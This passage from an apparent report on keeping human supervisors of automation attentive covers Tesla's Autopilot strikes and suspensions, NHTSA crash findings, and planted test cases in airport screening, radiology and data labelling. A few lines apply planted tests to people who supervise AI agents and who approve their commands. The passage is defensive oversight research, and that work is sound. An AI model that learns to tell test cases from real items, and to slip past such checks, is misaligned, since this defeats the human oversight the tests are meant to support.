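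Studies of traffic enforcement are closer to the problem of inattentive drivers. Libor Dušek and Christian Traxler followed more than a million cars past speed cameras in the Czech Republic. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and stayed down for at least two years, while a higher fine had little additional effect. Markus Gehrsitz studied a German rule that suspends a driver's licence for a month after repeated speeding within 365 days. He compared drivers just inside the 365-day limit with drivers just outside it, and found that the suspension cut reoffending over the next year by 20 percent.

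Gehrsitz's result is the best reason to think that a temporary ban can change what people do after it ends. But losing a licence is much worse than losing a steering feature, and drivers usually choose to speed, whereas their attention often drifts unintentionally. Suspensions are also slower and much less certain than lockouts, which come quickly and reliably once a driver has ignored enough warnings. In the month-long study of new Tesla users, 3,858 alerts led to only 16 lockouts, and it takes five lockouts to trigger a suspension.

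### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

Tesla extended suspensions to Autopilot because of a federal investigation. NHTSA opened the investigation in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles, and expanded it in June 2022 as EA22002. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024) summarises the agency's review of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023.

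It set 489 of them aside. Another vehicle was at fault in 165, the data were too thin in 131, and 75 involved the test version of FSD. In most of the rest, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash. The remaining 467 were of three types:

| Type of crash | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | The Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path |
| Loss of grip | 145 | The Tesla slid off a wet or slippery road |
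| Accidental override | 111 | The driver switched off the automated steering, apparently without realising, while cruise control kept the car moving |

Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 frontal crashes in which investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. That time was at least five seconds in 59 of the crashes, including 19 where it was at least 10 seconds. It was less than two seconds in only eight.

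Few drivers used that time to brake or steer. Among 135 crashes with records of the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked only in the last second or not at all, and 78 percent steered only in the last second or not at all. In July 2023 a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a truck that was turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, which was much like another Tesla's near Williston seven years earlier.

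NHTSA concluded that Tesla's Autopilot allowed drivers to do very little and had a weak system for keeping them engaged. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and switched its own steering off if they persisted. The rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed steering themselves. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much.

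These figures establish that in dozens of cases a driver had time to act and did not. They cannot show how often Autopilot drivers are inattentive, because drivers who notice a hazard and brake in time do not appear in a set of crashes. They also cannot give a crash rate, because Tesla does not automatically learn of most crashes in which no airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police report.

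NHTSA also found that these drivers had met Tesla's requirements for attention at the time. A driver who passes the attention check gets no strike, however distracted they are, so a suspension could have prevented one of these crashes only if the driver had failed the check several times on earlier trips.

### The five parts of the recall

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023, covering 2,031,220 cars. It stated that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, but accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists its five parts:

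| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realise that the steering has switched off | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk; an accidental override then cancels cruise control as well, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements on the approach to traffic lights and signs |
| Drivers stop watching as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
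| Drivers stop watching later in the trip | A one-week suspension after five lockouts, or three if the cabin camera is not available |
| Alerts are too easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

Only the suspension is a penalty. In its letter, NHTSA also explains how a driver gets locked out, but it uses "strike" for a smaller lapse, and three strikes make one strikeout. A driver can get a strike by letting an alert escalate or by receiving frequent warnings. Counting frequent warnings could catch people who answer every alert promptly and then look away again, as the new Tesla users learned to do. But neither Tesla nor NHTSA has specified how many warnings count as frequent, and NHTSA adds that other conditions may apply.

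Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

### Twenty crashes after the update

NHTSA closed EA22002 on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query, RQ24009, the same day to find out whether the remedy worked. The opening summary, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, with no recorded injuries. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip and five involved an accidental override.

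Twenty crashes in a little over four months is fewer than five a month, compared with the roughly 17 a month of the same three types that NHTSA counted in the last year of EA22002. The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate any of the three types. Whether it made them rarer is unclear, because the later count was preliminary, many cars did not have the update for the whole period, and NHTSA gave no mileage for either count.

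NHTSA also had more specific concerns. Its engineers covered the cabin camera in cars with and without the update and found no difference in when the warnings began. At least in this respect, a driver who blocked the camera could carry on as before the recall. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on or off from a menu, even while driving. Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the new checks that follow activation. It had also released separate updates to reduce skids and some high-speed crashes in turn lanes, and NHTSA asked why these were not part of the recall.

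In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly counts of strikes, strikeouts and suspensions. It also asked how many were on record for each car that had crashed. Tesla had until 1 July to reply. The agency does not appear to have closed the query or published any finding on the suspensions.

### A shorter memory for strikes

Tesla had used suspensions on the test version of FSD before the recall. In 2021, drivers lost access after three lockouts (Not Tesla App, *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension*). By the following summer the limit was five, but suspended drivers had to wait for a future software release to regain access. "We have no idea when that release will come," wrote one suspended owner in CleanTechnica (2022). Tesla then set the suspension at two weeks (Tesla North, *Tesla FSD Beta Strikeouts Now Last 2 Weeks*, 2023) and later cut it to about one (Not Tesla App, *Tesla has reduced the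 FSD suspension to one week*).

The suspension has stayed at a week since then, but strikes have become easier to lose. In May 2024 Tesla began to remove one strike for each week of use without another. Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* reports that it halved this period in September 2025. The manual still gave 3.5 days in August 2026. Dividing a year by each period gives

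365 ÷ 7 ≈ 52  and  365 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 104.

A driver who always let one strike expire before earning the next could get about 52 lockouts a year under the old rule and 104 under the new one without being suspended. A driver who kept four strikes on record all year could get just four more under either rule, because they could earn each further strike only after an old one expired.

Hardly anyone plans lockouts this carefully. If they come at random, the chance that a lockout leads straight to a suspension depends on how often they occur. The table gives the chance that four more follow, each before the previous strike expires:

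| Average time between lockouts | Strikes expire after 7 days | Strikes expire after 3.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.19% | 0.015% |
| 7 days | 16% | 2.4% |
| 2 days | 88% | 47% |

The true chances are somewhat higher, since a driver can also reach five strikes more slowly, with some expiring along the way. The shorter expiry protects careful drivers who get an occasional false alarm, but they were unlikely to be suspended anyway. It makes far more difference to drivers who ignore alerts so often that they are locked out every week, and those are the drivers who should be suspended.

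Tesla North took the change as a sign of growing confidence in the software. Tesla was about to release FSD version 14, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said the new version would nag drivers much less. More reliable software makes each lapse in attention less dangerous, but it also gives people more reason to stop watching.

### Texting and subscriptions

A penalty deters people only if they believe the company will impose it. In December 2025 someone on X asked Musk whether drivers could text while using the latest version of FSD, and he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). A month earlier he had told shareholders that the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road". Texting while driving is illegal in almost every US state, and Alexandra Mueller of IIHS told Rogelberg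 that partial automation doesn't mean "you suddenly can kick back and text".

Despite Musk's remark, the August 2026 manual still forbids handheld devices and describes a warning that appears if the camera detects one. But far more drivers will have heard about the remark than have read the manual. NHTSA sent Tesla an undated letter about a feature that the agency feared would encourage drowsy people to use FSD. It asked whether Tesla stood by the manual's requirement that drivers pay attention, and how the company reconciled this with "conflicting public statements".

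Tesla also profits when people keep using the system. Musk's pay package depends partly on reaching 10 million active FSD subscriptions. In January 2026 he announced that Tesla would stop selling FSD for a one-time fee after 14 February, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026). A suspended subscriber can cancel, whereas a customer who paid $8,000 up front can't get the money back.

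Suspensions cost Tesla nothing, because the company keeps charging for the subscription. InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man's Full Self-Driving For 5 Days* describes an owner who complained in October 2025 that Tesla had paused his access but not his subscription. Crashes can be very expensive, however, and in August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla therefore has commercial reasons to prevent the worst misuse, but also to avoid annoying the much larger number of customers who lapse without crashing. There is no public evidence that Tesla shortened the expiry period to keep subscribers, but it sets the rule alone and has a financial interest in the result.

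### Gadgets that fool the sensors

Suspensions also give drivers another reason to cheat, because a weight on the wheel can now help them avoid suspension as well as alerts. Teslarati, a Tesla news site, notes that some people promote such workarounds for money. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by August 2026 some owners were also posting videos of themselves gaming and watching television while FSD drove.

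In 2018 the US regulator NHTSA ordered the company behind the Autopilot Buddy, a magnetic weight that imitated a hand on the steering wheel, to stop selling it to American drivers. The company soon began selling it again as a phone mount. US law forbids carmakers, dealers and repair shops from disabling equipment that a federal safety standard requires, but no such standard requires driver monitoring. The ban also does not apply to owners working on their own cars.

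Tesla threatens a harsher penalty. According to its manual, anyone who uses a device to defeat the attention checks may permanently lose the feature. Tesla does not appear to have published how many people it has banned. If the deterrence research applies here, a small improvement in detecting these devices would probably deter more people than the threat of a permanent ban, since people buy them because they expect not to be caught.

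### Repeat offenders and confused owners

The argument for suspensions is that a few people cause much of the trouble. In the month-long study, one driver lapsed repeatedly despite alerts and lockouts, while most of the others were never locked out. A rule that suspends people for a week after five lockouts would not affect most of these drivers, but it would keep a persistent offender off the system whether or not they learned anything.

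It is harder to say whether that week is safer. A suspended driver can still use adaptive cruise control. Someone who would have read messages while FSD steered may also read them while steering by hand, which is probably more dangerous. A suspension helps if the driver pays more attention without the automation or comes back with better habits.

Punishment also comes too late to prevent some crashes. Both BlueCruise drivers in the crashes the NTSB investigated had looked up soon after their last alert, so even a scheme like Tesla's might not have locked them out, let alone suspended them. Criminal charges, such as those prosecutors brought against the operator of an Uber test car, come even later.

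Some owners don't understand what they have done wrong. Aregay, a motoring writer, describes a Cybertruck owner in Michigan who thought the penalties were random. He was serving a week's suspension when his 80-year-old wife fell and they had to drive to hospital. An article in Torque News attributes suspensions to "critical disengagements", including those that follow a failure to keep a safe distance or obey a traffic signal. But according to Tesla's manual, only lockouts for inattention count, and a driver who takes over gets no strike.

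That mistake could be dangerous, because a driver who believes taking over leads to a strike may hesitate before braking. Tesla could reduce the confusion by explaining each strike when the trip ends. Drivers can currently look up how many strikes they have left in a settings menu. In the Dutch edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, drivers must watch a video and pass a quiz before using the system, and these would be good places to explain the rule.

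Strikes also apply to the car, regardless of who was driving. This may encourage family members to monitor each other's driving, but someone who did nothing wrong can lose the feature because of another household member's lapses.

### What would show that suspensions work

Weekly counts of suspensions would show how often Tesla uses the penalty, but not whether it changes drivers' behaviour. Comparing drivers before and after a suspension would not settle this either, because people get suspended after an unusually bad spell and many would improve anyway.

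Gehrsitz's study of German licences suggests a better way to measure the effect of suspensions. Some Tesla drivers get a fifth lockout an hour before one of their earlier strikes expires and lose access for a week. Others get it an hour after the strike expires and keep access. The two groups should otherwise be almost identical, so the suspension would probably explain any later difference between them. If 40 percent of the unsuspended drivers had another lockout within a month, and suspensions cut that share to 32 percent, about 560 drivers in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Tesla may well have enough cases, since FSD covered nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, according to the company.

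The researchers would also have to measure more than lockouts, because a drop in lockouts could mean only that drivers had learned how long they can ignore an alert, or had bought a steering-wheel weight. The cabin camera could record how much of each trip drivers spend looking away, and how often something blocks its view. The study should also count crashes that happen with the automation off, because suspended drivers may be more dangerous when they steer for themselves.

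Neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published such a comparison, or even the weekly counts. The public figures are mostly crash totals. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. This total cannot show whether penalties work without the miles driven and the strikes on each car's record. NHTSA asked for both in 2024, so it may already have some of the answer, but Tesla could ask the agency to keep its data confidential.

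## Planted test cases

A planted test checks whether a supervisor stops failures by putting an artificial one into the work stream. For example, a manager might slip a forged invoice into a bookkeeper's pile to see whether the bookkeeper pays it. Lockouts and suspensions instead respond to signs of inattention, such as an unanswered alert.

An attention check only tests whether someone is there. Many online surveys include an instruction such as "choose 'strongly agree' for this question" to catch people who click at random, and a train's alerter similarly detects a driver who has collapsed. Someone can pass either check while doing the actual job badly. Forged invoices planted among real ones test a bookkeeper's actual work, because the bookkeeper can't reliably catch them without examining the invoices.

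Organisations plant test cases to measure how often supervisors catch failures, to give them targets more often, and to give them feedback. These aims can conflict. Tests used for measurement must be about as hard to catch as real failures, and a few a day may be enough. Making targets noticeably more frequent takes many more tests, and people start to recognise them. Feedback helps people learn from a miss, but it also shows them what the tests look like. The method suits desk work better than driving, because leaving a stopped car on a motorway to test whether a driver brakes would be dangerous.

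### Why people miss rare targets

The main reason to make targets more frequent is the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

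Each signal on Mackworth's clock was over in a second. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a scan, by contrast, stays on the screen until the person moves on, so a brief lapse in attention is less likely to explain a miss. People seem instead to stop searching too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people answer "nothing there" faster and look at fewer objects in each image.

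A person who has answered "no" hundreds of times can miss a target by pressing the button before finishing the search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes experiments in which people could correct their last answer. This removed these misses in easy searches, but people still missed more of the rare targets in difficult ones.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because they want much stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's response criterion became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.1), while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Radiologists and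 airport staff did not differ reliably from novices.

The criterion can also move the other way. When Wolfe and Michael Van Wert put a target in 98 percent of simulated bags, people raised more false alarms, according to the abstract that Schneier (2010) quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*.

People also seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears. Players of an airport screening game found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Making one kind of target common doesn't necessarily help people find another. Chen and Howe describe a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which a water bottle was a target in 44 percent of trials, but people still missed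 as many of the guns, which appeared in 1 percent. Frequent tools did help people find a rare tool. So if every test for the supervisor of an AI agent involves a deleted file, the supervisor may still miss a leaked password.

### Bursts of frequent targets

The 2007 experiments also tested several remedies. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help, nor did having them search in pairs. Interrupting the routine with short bursts of frequent targets worked best.

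In the experiment Chen and Howe describe, people searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2 percent of which contained a target, without learning whether they were right. Ten bursts of 40 extra bags were spread among these. Half of the bags in each burst contained a target, and people received feedback on their answers. With the bursts, people missed no more targets in the long, quiet stretches than in the bursts. But they also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a target, while their sensitivity, or ability to recognise one, stayed about the same. The bursts also added 400 bags, or 40 percent more work.

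In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues tested a burst of frequent threats with 125 newly trained American airport security officers. The officers searched three sets of simulated bags with few threats, then a set in which half the bags contained a threat, then another set with few. They received feedback only in the set with frequent threats. They found more threats in the final set than in the first three, and also became more willing to report one. Chen and Howe add that sensitivity improved too, as it did in a similar study of specialists who look for cervical cancer cells. Since all the officers did the sets in the same order, practice may explain some of the improvement. The benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

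Feedback can make the problem worse if people get it on every item. Caruso and colleagues found that people's criteria shifted more towards "nothing there" when they were told after each answer whether it was right. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms negative answers. In the burst experiments, people got feedback only while targets were common. An organisation that wants its reviewers to stay suspicious should therefore give them feedback on planted tests and real failures, but not each time they pass a harmless item.

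Greater suspicion can create a lot of extra work. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, a supervisor with a sensitivity of 2 who relaxes a strict criterion (*c* = 1) to a neutral one raises about 4,000 extra false alarms for each extra harmful item caught. At one minute per false alarm, that is about 66 hours of work. An airport might accept that much work to find a bomb, but a publisher would not do it to find a clumsy sentence.

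### Planted mammograms

About three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. To find out how many cancers radiologists miss because cancer is rare, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe planted 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, in a hospital's normal workload. They spread these over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

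Wolfe suggests in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity may explain about half of the cancers that screening misses. But the two settings differed in other ways. Radiologists in the second session knew that a false alarm would not send any woman for further tests, which may have made it easier to report a suspicious shape.

Chen and Howe tested whether planted cases could help readers find more cancers. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third decides. The experiment compared this arrangement with having one person read each image and spend the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share of images with targets from 4 to 44 percent. The participants, mostly students, knew about the extra images and received feedback on them.

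When participants searched for the letter T, planted tests probably raised their hit rate and may have slightly improved their sensitivity. In a second experiment, participants looked for blurred discs that resembled tumours. Their hit rate probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 percent, and sensitivity showed no sign of improving. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only about 14 first readers, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. But at a 20 percent false-alarm rate, one in five healthy women would be sent for unnecessary tests.

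### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports have used planted tests on a much larger scale. In threat image projection (TIP), software adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a real passenger's bag. Screeners, the security officers who examine the scans, press a button when they suspect a threat. A message immediately shows whether the suspected item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the scan again without it, in case the bag also contains a real threat. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

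Airports typically add fictional threats to between 1 and 4 percent of bags. In the European Union, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people posing as passengers tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the fictional threats were more likely to catch the real items. An earlier study by Stephen Mitroff and colleagues found this link in one dataset but not in another.

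*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that screeners caught 79.5 percent of the items in the covert tests, which was lower than their score on the fictional threats. TIP therefore overstates how many real items screeners would catch, though it helps identify the weaker screeners. The study supports TIP as a measurement, but it had no comparison group working without TIP, so it provides no evidence that seeing fictional threats makes screeners better at finding real ones.

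Covert tests elsewhere have had much worse results. Police Magazine (2007) reported that in 2006 screeners in Los Angeles missed fake bombs in 75 percent of 70 tests, and screeners at O'Hare in Chicago missed them in 60 percent of 75. The Los Angeles screeners may have been less skilled than the European ones, or their tests may have been harder. A catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tests were.

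### Gold-standard questions

Companies that pay people to label data, for example by tagging photographs or rating search results, plant "gold-standard" questions, whose correct answers the company already knows. A platform might require workers to get 80 percent of them right and drop those who do worse. Some platforms also show workers the correct answer after a mistake.

Gold-standard questions can measure false alarms as well as misses, because some of them can be harmless items that a worker should pass. Without harmless items, a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Many threat image projection (TIP) systems can't measure false alarms.

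The mix of correct answers in the test questions also affects accuracy. In 2010 John Le and colleagues studied workers rating search results and varied how often each rating was the correct answer to the gold-standard questions. Workers were most accurate when the correct answers were spread evenly across the possible ratings. This is probably because workers learn from the tests which answers to expect, much as people in a visual search learn how often to expect a target.

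### How many tests are enough

Suppose one item in 10,000 is truly harmful and one in 200 is a test. For every 10,000 items, reviewers then meet about 50 tests and one real failure, or 51 targets:

| Share of items that are tests | Targets per 10,000 items | Share of items that are targets | Extra items to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01% | None |
| One in 200 | 51 | 0.51% | 0.5% |
| One in 35 | 287 | 2.9% | 3% |
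| One in two | 5,001 | 50% | 100% |

Planting one test case in every 200 makes targets 51 times as common and adds very little work. But targets are still much rarer than in Wolfe's bursts or at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, where the share was 2.9 percent. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used 2 to 5 percent as their low level, and few went below 1 percent, so they are little help in estimating how much reviewers would improve if targets rose from 0.01 to 0.5 percent.

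Some evidence suggests that modest increases in how often threats appear help. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* reports that in simulated video surveillance, people missed about 45 percent of threats when two occurred in two hours, but 25 percent when there were 25. The first figure may be imprecise unless many people took part, because each session had only two threats.

To measure a catch rate, the number of tests matters more than how often they appear. If a reviewer catches a share *p* of *n* tests, a common formula for the 95 percent interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

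[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| Tests caught | Observed catch rate | 95% interval | Work needed at one test in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% | 4,000 items |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% | 20,000 items |

A reviewer who spends 10 seconds on each item takes about 11 hours to encounter 20 tests and 56 hours to encounter 100. Twenty tests can expose a reviewer who approves everything, but they are too few to reliably distinguish one who catches 80 percent of failures from one who catches 95 percent. The interval also applies only to failures like those in the tests.

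Penalties therefore need to be based on more than a few tests. Suppose a company suspends reviewers who catch fewer than 80 percent of the planted cases in a batch. If each batch has 20 cases, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 90 percent will fail about one batch in 23 by chance, or about one every six weeks of full-time work. With 100 cases per batch, the chance of failing a batch falls below one in 1,000.

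Buser and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared screeners with each other. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the tests were hard enough. That is adequate for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person. If the reliability with the original number of tests is *r*, multiplying that number by *k* gives

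new reliability = *kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

By this formula, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 tests and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 390. The screeners in the study took an average of 345 every six months.

### Tests that look like tests

Planted tests measure much less if people can recognise them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images from their own airport, to which software had added a threat. The screeners judged 34 percent unrealistic, either because the added item looked wrong or because no attacker would hide it that way, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged only 8 percent unrealistic when the software had placed the threat inside a bag, compared with 65 percent when it had placed the threat among loose items in a tray.

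Airports could use bags more often for these tests, but the researchers advise against leaving out trays completely, since screeners might then stop checking them carefully. Airports could also prepare whole images in advance and discard the unconvincing ones. This works only where screeners can't see the actual luggage, because they could otherwise notice that it doesn't match the image.

People can also learn to recognise realistic tests if they see them repeatedly. Alessandro Checco and colleagues showed in 2018 that data labellers who pool information could identify gold-standard questions, because companies reuse a limited set. The airport in the Buser study replaced at least 10 percent of its images every year, but scores still rose over the four years, probably because screeners had learned to recognise the images. As scores bunched near the top, it took more tests to tell screeners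 apart. According to Buser, a reliability of 0.7 required 92 tests in the first six months and 205 in the last six months.

Reviewers may also learn to catch only the kinds of failure that appear in tests. Designers can plant only failures they have thought of, and an AI system may fail in other ways. Basing tests on real past failures helps, as does regularly adding new kinds. An organisation can also have someone recheck a random sample of approved items. If reviewers catch 95 percent of tests but rechecks keep finding failures they missed, the tests are too easy or of the wrong kind. But where one item in 10,000 is harmful, even a sample of 10,000 will often contain no missed failures, so it makes sense to recheck the riskiest items more often.

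### Resentment and escaped tests

Some people will resent planted tests as a trick, especially if they spend half an hour on a problem that turns out to be fake. An organisation can reduce this resentment by telling people that tests exist and what happens to the results. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted images because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists, and the participants still became more willing to report a target. The screeners in the Buser study also knew about the tests. Supervisors can know that tests exist, as long as they can't tell which items are tests.

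It is fairer and statistically sounder to use early misses for training and reserve penalties for a long run of poor results. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect more realistic tests to help too, because screeners would see their scores as a more valid judgement of their work.

A planted test item can do harm if testers fail to remove it. In January 2010 Slovak police hid explosives in passengers' luggage at Poprad airport to test a sniffer dog. They left one sample in a bag, and the bag's owner unknowingly flew it to Dublin. Irish police arrested him and later released him without charge. TIP avoids this danger because the bomb exists only as an image.

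Planted tests in office work can have real consequences as well. A company might pay a forged invoice, or release software with a planted fault. The organisation should make each test harmless even if the supervisor approves it, for example by using a bank account that can't receive money. Software should also remove the test automatically after the decision, whatever the supervisor chose. Making tests harmless matters even more with an AI agent, because a command can run as soon as someone approves it. Researchers who plant dangerous commands among approval prompts need to ensure that approving one does nothing.

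## Active control, shifts and second observers

Planted tests, alerts and suspensions put pressure on supervisors to do their job properly, but the job stays just as dull. An organisation can instead change the job so that paying attention takes less effort. It can have supervisors do part of the work by hand, limit how long they watch, or have a second person watch with them.

### Steering together with the car

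Drivers who keep their hands on the wheel can feel steering corrections that are too small to see, and they tend to respond sooner when they need to take over.

Some partial automation discourages this by switching off its steering whenever the driver turns the wheel. With cooperative steering, lane centring stays on while the driver moves within the lane, for example to leave more room beside a truck. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 American owners, split almost equally between four makers. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist had cooperative steering, while Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise did not.

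The owners watched three videos filmed from a car of the make they owned, with the automation on, and answered questions about what they would do. In the first, the road was empty. In the second, the car passed a pickup and trailer whose wheels touched the lane line. In the third, the pickup had also been swerving in and out of its lane. Owners of cooperative systems differed from the others as follows, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

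| Scene | More likely to steer to one side | Less likely to keep both hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 36% (3 to 77%) | 3% (not significant) |
| Pickup on the lane line | 26% (8 to 45%) | 40% (9 to 61%) |
| Swerving pickup | 29% (12 to 46%) | 48% (22 to 67%) |

The steering figures account for what people said they would do without automation, and the hands figures account for how often they usually drove hands-free. The relative differences in the last column look large because few people in either group would have kept their hands off the wheel. For the swerving pickup, about 10 percent of owners without cooperative steering and 5 percent of owners with it would have done so.

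In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests that drivers may hesitate to steer because it is "a pain to reactivate the system again and again". But most owners in all four groups, including those whose system was not cooperative, believed that theirs was. Drivers may have picked up a habit from the car without noticing how it works, or people who like to steer may be more likely to buy Fords and Nissans. The survey also recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do on the road.

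An earlier survey has similar results and the same weakness. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes interviews with about 600 owners. Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* reports that Autopilot and Super Cruise users were more likely than ProPILOT users to do things that took their hands off the wheel or eyes off the road.

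Cooperative steering also allows drivers to take part but does not require them to. In the 2024 survey, 18 percent of Ford owners said they drove hands-free all the time, the highest share of any group. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened in cars with cooperative steering. Mueller and colleagues suggest that some drivers need a system that requires them to steer regularly, but they acknowledge that most of these systems are meant for straight roads, where there is little steering to do.

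Designers could keep drivers steering by automating only the speed. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covers ten people who drove a Volvo S90 for a month. With Pilot Assist, which also steers, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement by the end of the month as at the start. They were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. With cruise control alone, they were less likely to disengage than when driving unaided, and this changed little over the month. But only four of the ten still used cruise control by itself once they knew both systems. IIHS also compared cruise control with unaided driving before it corrected errors in its video coding.

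### Taking back the whole task

A supervisor can also take over the whole task for a while and then hand it back. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation much like the one in the earlier complacency experiments. In one group, everyone took over the gauges from the computer for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been missing too many of the computer's failures took over. A control group never did.

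Everyone detected few failures in the first 40 minutes with the automation. After the 10 minutes of manual work, both groups that had taken over detected significantly more of the later failures. The second version interrupts only the people who are missing failures, so the organisation has to know who they are, which usually requires planted tests.

People who correct the gauges by hand deal with every fault, whereas people who supervise the computer need to act only on the faults it misses. This manual work may therefore help partly in the same way as the bursts of frequent targets that help baggage screeners. It may also weaken a fixed belief that the gauges need no attention. If the benefit comes from frequent faults, ten minutes of manual driving on an empty road would help less than ten minutes at the simulator, because little would go wrong. Handing control of a car to someone who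 has stopped paying attention is also dangerous, so the driver would need plenty of warning.

### Side tasks for Waymo's test drivers

Small extra tasks can keep a supervisor awake while the automation still does the main job. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, gives them to the people who supervise its test vehicles. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) proposes ways to prevent, monitor and reduce fatigue on these drives, and suggests that these methods could also apply to cars with less automation.

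According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022), either the driver or the software can start a short mental task during a monotonous stretch. The tasks appear to include questions about the weather or the road, which the driver answers with a button on the steering wheel. A question about the road is better than a puzzle because the driver has to look outside to answer it. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) notes that watching videos may relieve some of the fatigue of automated driving but takes drivers' eyes off the road. Even conversation makes drivers look less at important objects and makes them more likely to look at something without noticing it.

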